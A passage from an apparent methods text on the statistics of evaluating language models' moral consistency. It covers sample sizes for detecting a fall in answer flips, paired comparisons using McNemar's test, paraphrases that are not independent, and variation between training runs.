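n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases in each condition. For a fall in flips from 14% to 7%, roughly what De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found on ambiguous scenarios, n is 297. Their 680 scenarios were more than enough, but a test set of 50 would probably miss such a change.

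Testing both models on the same pairs can reduce the number needed, because only the pairs on which the models differ provide evidence of a change. If training removes flips on 9% of pairs and creates new ones on 2%, about 175 pairs are enough. McNemar's test is then the right analysis, because it compares the number of removed flips with the number of new ones.

All these figures assume independent cases, and several versions of one case aren't independent. Suppose a model chooses to disclose in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of runs on five paraphrases of a scenario, with 100 runs each. Treating the 500 runs as independent gives an average of 50% with a margin of error of about 4 points. But the paraphrases are a sample of possible wordings, and with only five of them the margin is about 39 points. Reducing it requires more paraphrases, because more runs on the same five would hardly help.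 Similarly, measuring consistency across moral cases more precisely requires more cases, however many versions each one has.

The margin of error also needs to reflect variation between training runs. Suppose a model has a flip rate of 14% before training, and three runs of a method reduce it to 5%, 7% and 12%. The average is 8% with a 95% margin of 9 percentage points, so the interval still includes the starting rate. Five runs with the same average and spread would have a margin of 4.5 points, which would exclude it. Adding test cases makes each run's rate more precise but can't show how much the next run would differ.
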